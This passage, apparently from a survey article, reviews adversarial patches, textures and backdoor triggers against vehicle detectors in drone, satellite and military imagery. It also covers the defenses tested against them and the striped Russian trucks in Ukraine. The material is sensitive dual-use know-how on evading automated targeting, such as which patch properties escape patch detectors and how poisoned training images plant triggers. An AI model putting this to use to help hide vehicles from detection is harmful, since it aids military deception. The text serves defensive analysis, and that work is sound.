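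A locator would also have to tell camouflage from ordinary decoration. Suryanto and colleagues compare ACTIVE's pattern to real graffiti, and vans with printed advertising are common. In their DTA paper, they note that painting a car is legal, whereas altering a traffic sign is illegal and the authorities are likely to remove the change.

If the locator did find the whole pattern, the mask would cover nearly all the bodywork, much as it covers the wearer in the clothing study. The windows, wheels and lights would remain visible, and these help a detector a good deal. Di and colleagues noticed that detectors sometimes used them to label the wrapped car as a truck or a bus. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, the AP for a car with ACTIVE's texture was 65 from ground level, where the tires were in view, and 0 from 45 degrees up. A detector might therefore still recognize a masked car from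 the roadside but not from a tall mast. Someone could test this by running the existing locators on photographs like those of the Peugeot, with and without the film, and counting how often a detector still finds the car after masking.

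## Overhead imagery and military vehicles

A drone or satellite camera may see little of a car except its roof, and the whole vehicle may be only a few dozen pixels long. Armies search such images for vehicles, so a patch that worked from the air would be useful to anyone with a vehicle to hide, though much less so if the patch were easy to spot.

### Patches that give the vehicle away

Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested how easily adversarial patches can be detected. The defender runs a vehicle detector alongside a second detector trained to draw boxes around patches. If the second detector finds a patch, it also locates the vehicle the patch was hiding.

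The first test used ten patches from two earlier studies, one on hiding people and one on hiding aircraft. Software pasted them onto 1,667 satellite image tiles. The size and position of each patch varied at random, according to Van Etten, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a blog post about the same test. On 1,029 other images, the patch detector reached an F1 of 0.999. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one score between 0 and 1:

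$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector that finds 80 of 100 patches and draws 20 false boxes has a precision and recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.8. If it finds only 50 but draws no false boxes, its F1 is 0.67. A score of 0.999 is almost perfect, but the detector was tested on the same ten patches it had trained on, so the test measured only how well it recognized those patches.

The second, harder test used VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs taken from many heights and angles, in which the median labeled object is 34 pixels across. Van Etten trained a detector to find cars, vans, trucks and buses, and it averaged an F1 of 0.55 without patches. Van Etten then made 24 new patches with a modified version of the code by Thys and colleagues. The main change let the patches be partly transparent, in the hope that they would be harder to notice. With an opacity of 0.4, a patch pixel of brightness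 50 on a car of brightness 200 gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 200 = 140.

The patches cut the average detection score for vehicles from 0.55 to 0.38, and the larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles best. Van Etten then trained a new detector to find the patches themselves, using ten of the 24 patches for training and all 24 for testing. It averaged 0.68, so the patches were easier to detect than the bare vehicles.

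Van Etten rated each of 24 patches as camouflage by the larger of two scores, one for detecting vehicles and one for detecting patches.

| Patch | Finding the vehicles | Finding the patches | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | – | 0.55 |
| Large, half transparent | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Large, gray, nearly opaque | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Small, half transparent | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
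| Black and white, opaque | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Black and white, slightly transparent | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The large half-transparent patch halves the vehicle detector's score, but the patch detector finds the patches with a score of 0.86, so the vehicle is easier to detect with the patch than without it. This is true of 19 of the 24 patches. Two small or faint patches lowered the combined score slightly, to 0.49, and one left it at 0.55.

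Only the two black-and-white patches made good camouflage. Van Etten suggests that the patch detector missed them because they were gray and its training patches were in color. But two of the ten training patches were gray, and the detector found four other gray patches that were not in its training data, with scores from 0.61 to 0.89. It is unclear why it missed these two. An attacker could find such patches without knowing the reason, by training their own patch detector, trying many patterns and keeping the ones that escape it.

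The combined score doesn't account for how rare patches are. Suppose a patch detector finds 90% of patches and draws one false box in every ten images. If 100 images contain 4,000 patched vehicles, it draws 3,600 correct boxes and 10 false ones. If they contain only one patched vehicle, it still draws 10 false boxes and at most one correct one. Van Etten's test images, which have patches on the vehicles throughout, are closer to the first case, while a real search would be closer to the second.

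Van Etten also did not print any of the patches. A half-transparent patch would be awkward to print because the car's color would have to be mixed into the pattern, so each car color would need its own print.

### Printed sheets on and around cars

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (May 2026) uses printed patterns, seen from the air, to attack a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead pictures of cars. It compares a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on the roof with three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 meters long and 20 cm wide.

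When software pasted in the patterns, the detector's mean AP fell from 56.2 to 6.0 with the roof sheet and to 7.5 with the strips. Random patterns of the same size and position cut it to 20.0 and 27.3, respectively, so well over half of the drop came from having any pattern there.

For the physical test, the researchers used pictures of three cars from a ten-story building at a height of about 40 meters and from a drone at about 60 meters. They divided the average objectness score with the pattern by the average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. From the building, the ratio ranged from 0.20 to 0.34 for the roof sheet and was 0.43 and 0.75 in the two tests of the strips. The ranking was the opposite in simulation, where the strips lowered objectness more than the roof sheet. The roof sheet moves with the car, but the strips work by changing the car's surroundings, and small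 errors in placement or viewpoint can spoil the effect.

These ratios don't show how many cars went undetected. If a car's score drops from 0.90 to 0.27, a detector with a cutoff of 0.5 misses it, but one with a cutoff of 0.25 still reports it. The table of physical results cites a 2022 study by Andrew Du and colleagues, so the photographs may be older than the paper.

In a digital experiment, the researchers varied the weight of the smoothness penalty while training the strips. At the best setting, the strips lowered objectness by 81%. With a weight 40 times as high, the pattern became almost a single flat color but still lowered objectness by 47%, compared with 21% for a random pattern. The researchers tested no defense, but these results imply that an attacker could give up nearly all the fine detail that gradient smoothing and Jedi measure and keep more than half of the effect.

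The same paper concludes that simulating rain, fog and snow during training doesn't strengthen the attack. This holds for the objectness scores, but by mean AP the patches trained with simulated weather were stronger in all six comparisons.

### A defense small enough for a drone

A drone that runs its own detector has little computing power to spare for a defense. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, built a small defense network with only about 1.2 million adjustable parameters, which added about 4% to the processing time per image. The network takes the picture and, without producing a mask, returns a version in which it has tried to paint back the part of the vehicle under the patch. The researchers trained it without adversarial patches, using VisDrone photographs in which they had covered parts of the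 vehicles with ordinary textures from a public collection.

The table gives the average attack success rate across seven detectors. Each pattern was added digitally and covered 20% of the vehicle's bounding box. In the first two rows, the figures with the defense are calculated from the relative improvements that Pathak and colleagues report.

| Pattern | No defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
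| Plain gray square | 53% | about 46% |
| Random noise | 55% | about 43% |
| Adversarial patch | 84% | 59% |

A plain, non-adversarial gray square hid about 53% of the vehicles, so a defense that located every adversarial patch perfectly and filled it with gray would still leave about that share hidden. In the tests on pedestrians, the choice of fill made little difference, because a person with a blank square on the chest is still easy to recognize. A small vehicle seen from above has fewer visible features left once part of it is covered. Pathak and colleagues trained a similar network to mask patches instead of restoring what was underneath, and found that masking alone wasn't enough.

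Pathak and colleagues' result is modest. The attack success rate of 59% is higher than the 53% that a perfect gray fill should give, so the network evidently leaves some of the pattern's influence in place. The attackers also optimized their patches against the undefended detectors. Pathak and colleagues expect patterns unlike the training textures to get past the network.

The paper's only printed patch was for toy cars at a scale of 1:50, photographed from heights of one to six feet. The paper shows one picture in which the defense makes the car detectable again, and gives no score.

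### Military vehicles at long range

All of the vehicles so far were civilian, but researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research organization, have worked with military ones. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used a public database of videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a pickup truck. Each vehicle drives in a circle 1,000 to 5,000 meters from the cameras. The cameras recorded visible light and mid-wave infrared, which shows heat.

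The researchers computed one faint pattern and laid it over every video frame, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. Unlike a patch or camouflage, this pattern could not be painted on a vehicle, so the attacker would need access to the camera or its data stream. Because the pattern covers the whole frame, a defense that locates patches would have no bounded region to find. The table shows mean AP for daytime infrared, with a pattern trained only on vehicles at 1,500 meters.

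| Distance in meters | No attack | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 5 |
| 2,500 | 69 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 48 | 8 |
| 3,500 | 50 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 1 |
| 4,500 | 10 | 0 |

The pattern cut mean AP by 89% on average, while random noise of the same strength cut it by less than 1%. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95%, but the median reduction across the seven distances is 90%.

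For camouflage, the column without an attack is more useful. Distance alone lowered the detector's score from 86 to 10, so at 4,500 meters a painted pattern could have lowered it little further.

The pattern also worked poorly on other sensors. Van Lier and colleagues trained a separate detector and pattern for each kind of recording. The visible-light pattern cut mean AP by 75% on visible-light recordings, but by only 7% on daytime infrared and 2% on nighttime infrared. The daytime infrared pattern transferred somewhat better, cutting mean AP by 29% on visible light. Fooling two sensors at once is therefore harder, at least with this kind of attack.

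### Triggers planted in training images

Military developers rarely have enough images of their own, so they often start from public image collections and models that others have trained. This exposes them to backdoor attacks. The attacker adds altered images to the training data, each with a small trigger patch and a false label, so that the trained model gives the false label whenever the trigger appears. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), also at TNO, tested in *AutoDetect* how well this works on military vehicles and whether a defender can find the altered images.

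Public datasets are scarce, so the study used a new one with 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, mostly seen from the ground. The attack did poorly, with the trigger changing the label in at most 39% of cases when 30% of the training images were altered. The models also put many clean images into the attacker's chosen class, often as many as images with the trigger, so the false labels may have had more effect than the trigger.

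Like NutNet, the defense uses an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs. It finds the 25 by 25 pixel square that the autoencoder reconstructs worst, and flags the image if the error there is unusually high compared with clean pictures. Liezenga and colleagues needed only 99 clean military images to set the normal range.

The trigger was 25 by 25 pixels and was pasted at 80% opacity into images of 320 by 320 pixels. The measure of detection was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a patched image gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the military images, AutoDetect scored 0.941 and PAD scored 0.902. On the everyday photographs of COCO, AutoDetect scored 0.965 and PAD only 0.633.

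Small triggers were much harder to detect. On COCO, AutoDetect scored 0.527 when the trigger was 15 pixels wide, barely better than guessing. Examining squares 15 pixels wide instead raised the score to 0.831, but a defender wouldn't know the right size in advance.

Only two of these five studies used printed patterns, and one of those printed them for toys.

| Study | Attack | Printed or digital | Defense tested |
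|---|---|---|---|
| Van Etten | Patches on satellite images and on vehicles seen from drones | Digital only | Patch detector |
| *Digital-to-Physical Transfer* | Patterns on and around cars | Both, on real cars | None |
| Pathak and colleagues | Patches on vehicles seen from drones | Digital, plus one printed example on a toy car | Restoration network |
| Van Lier and colleagues | Faint pattern over the whole frame | Digital only | None |
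| Liezenga and colleagues | Triggers in training images | Digital only | AutoDetect and others |

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks covered in white stripes began to spread on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels. They resemble dazzle paint, which the British navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The truck patterns are probably meant to disrupt the software on Ukrainian drones, which increasingly helps to find and track targets.

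The stripes cover the vehicle as an adversarial texture does, but none of the published accounts mentions anyone optimizing them against a detector. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, explains that detectors learn the shapes, markings and colors of the vehicles in their training pictures, and that Russian vehicles often share the same paint schemes. His comments appear in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, which summarizes a report by the broadcaster RFE/RL. A striped truck lacks some of the features the detector expects, but the stripes don't push the detector's score down the way an optimized pattern does.

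In DTA's simulator tests, even a random mosaic on a car hurt one detector badly and another only a little. Unfamiliar paint on a truck, such as stripes, could likewise have a large or small effect on detection.

Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation and AI at the University of Texas at Austin, says in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Lab, that any one paint job would have "a brief shelf life". Developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of vehicles with dazzle paint. The Russians could then change the paint, and the cycle would start again. Chapple's RFE/RL report, *Zebra Trucks*, gives the same view from AI experts.

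Retraining should work better against stripes than against optimized patterns. An attacker with a copy of the retrained detector can compute a new pattern against it, as Lee and colleagues did. As far as anyone has reported, the people painting the trucks have no such copy, so they can learn what works only by seeing which trucks get hit.

Repainting a truck is easier than getting pictures of newly painted enemy trucks. Newdick notes that developers can train models quickly on simulated scenes, yet it is unclear how hard it would be to keep up with constantly changing patterns. Retraining also poses a risk to bystanders. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warns in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

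The stripes might also help the drones. Newdick points out that developers could train a drone to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. This would apply Van Etten's combined score to a patch that covers the whole truck. Masking the stripes would also hide the truck from the detector, so an alarm that reports an unusual pattern at that spot would be more useful to the drone's operator.

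### Who authorizes a strike, and whether the paint works

A person looking at the image will probably notice a striped truck sooner than a green one, so the paint's effectiveness depends on how much of the targeting people still do. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's platform for defense technology, told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human", although AI may assist with parts of the targeting. Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) also describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators.

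It is less clear how autonomously the Hornet operates. Ukraine has used this US-made drone against supply routes since the spring of 2026. According to Euromaidan Press, its software picks out targets that operators can confirm or change, and one operator can supervise several drones. Some experts have suggested that it may also be able to find and strike targets on its own.

The paint can still be useful when a human must authorize an attack, because an operator can only approve a target that someone or something has found. If one person watches several drones, the software does more of the searching, and the operator may never notice a truck that it misses. Newdick assumes the paint is meant for this search phase, not the final approach.

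None of the accounts from June and July gives a measured effect, such as a detection rate for striped and plain trucks. Newdick wrote that the effect remained to be seen. One of the Russian bloggers quoted by Modern Ghana doubted that breaking up a truck's outline would affect modern algorithms at all, and added that the only way to find out was in combat. Combat results would be hard to interpret, since a striped truck may survive only because no drone flew over its road. An army that measured the effect would also have good reason to keep the result secret.

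Evidence on decoys is just as limited. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes how a fake radio call near Pokrovsk drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker, and argues that armies should also design deceptions for automated systems. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, calls the effect of such deceptions on automated systems "my proposal, not an observed result".

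### What differs from the laboratory

**Few pixels on the target.** Van Lier and colleagues calculate the width of a vehicle in the picture from its size and distance. With f for the camera's focal length in pixels, L and W for the vehicle's length and width, α for the angle from which the camera sees it and d for the distance, the width in pixels is

$$w = \frac{f\,\big(L\,|\sin\alpha| + W\,|\cos\alpha|\big)}{d}$$

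For example, a camera that takes pictures 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 3 degrees has a focal length of 320 / tan(1.5°), or about 12,200 pixels. The table shows how many pixels some objects would fill, with the vehicle side-on.

| Object | 1,000 m | 2,500 m | 4,500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 7 m long | 86 | 34 | 19 |
| Patch 1 m wide | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Stripe 30 cm wide | 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

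At every distance in the table, the patch is smaller than the 15 pixels at which AutoDetect did hardly better than guessing. At 4,500 meters, each stripe is narrower than a pixel, so white and green stripes blend into one pale shade. In the image, the truck then has an unusual color but an intact outline. The pattern becomes sharper, however, as an attack drone approaches its target.

**Netting and added armor.** Vehicles on both sides of the war in Ukraine carry nets, metal cages and spikes against drones, and some Russian trucks have carried logs as armor. Nets can set off an entropy locator, as foliage does. A cage hides the outline that a detector relies on, so a tank with ordinary protection can be as unfamiliar to the detector as one painted to fool it. Russian crews have also laid old tires on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central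 Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have trouble recognizing a plane with tires on its wings. A false-alarm rate measured on clean street photographs is a poor estimate of the rate in scenes like these.

None of the five aerial and military studies tested dirty vehicles. Mud would probably weaken an optimized pattern by covering parts of it and, like poor printing, dulling its colors. It also leaves irregular brown patches on vehicles with no pattern, and a defense trained only on clean vehicles might flag those patches as adversarial.

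**Thermal cameras and radar.** Marijan says stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat, because this kind of paint doesn't change how a vehicle looks in infrared. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, is more cautious, since the answer depends partly on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. The clothing with aluminum film shows that a pattern can be designed to target thermal cameras too. Radar measures reflected radio waves, so ordinary paint should have little effect on it, but decoys for radar also exist. According to Maurin, Russia flies cheap foam and wooden drones with a lens that gives them a radar signature close to that of an armed drone.

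Training images of military vehicles are scarce. The collection that Liezenga and colleagues built is tiny compared with COCO's roughly 328,000 images. A locator trained on examples would need pictures of military vehicles with patterns on them, ideally patterns that were printed and photographed in the field. Liezenga and colleagues call for such datasets and say they are hard to make. Defenses that are trained on ordinary photographs avoid part of this problem, though AutoDetect did slightly worse on the military images than on everyday ones.

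**Secrecy.** An attacker usually can't get a copy of a military detector, so they would have to design a pattern on another model, and many patterns transfer badly. Secrecy protects a detector less well on a drone, which can crash nearly intact behind enemy lines. Van Lier and colleagues list reverse engineering of captured hardware among the ways to obtain a model, and developers who build on public models also give attackers a starting point. With a copy of the detector, an attacker could replace hand-painted stripes with a computed texture. The texture would still have to work after printing and in real light, which removed most of the effect of the camouflage on the Peugeot.
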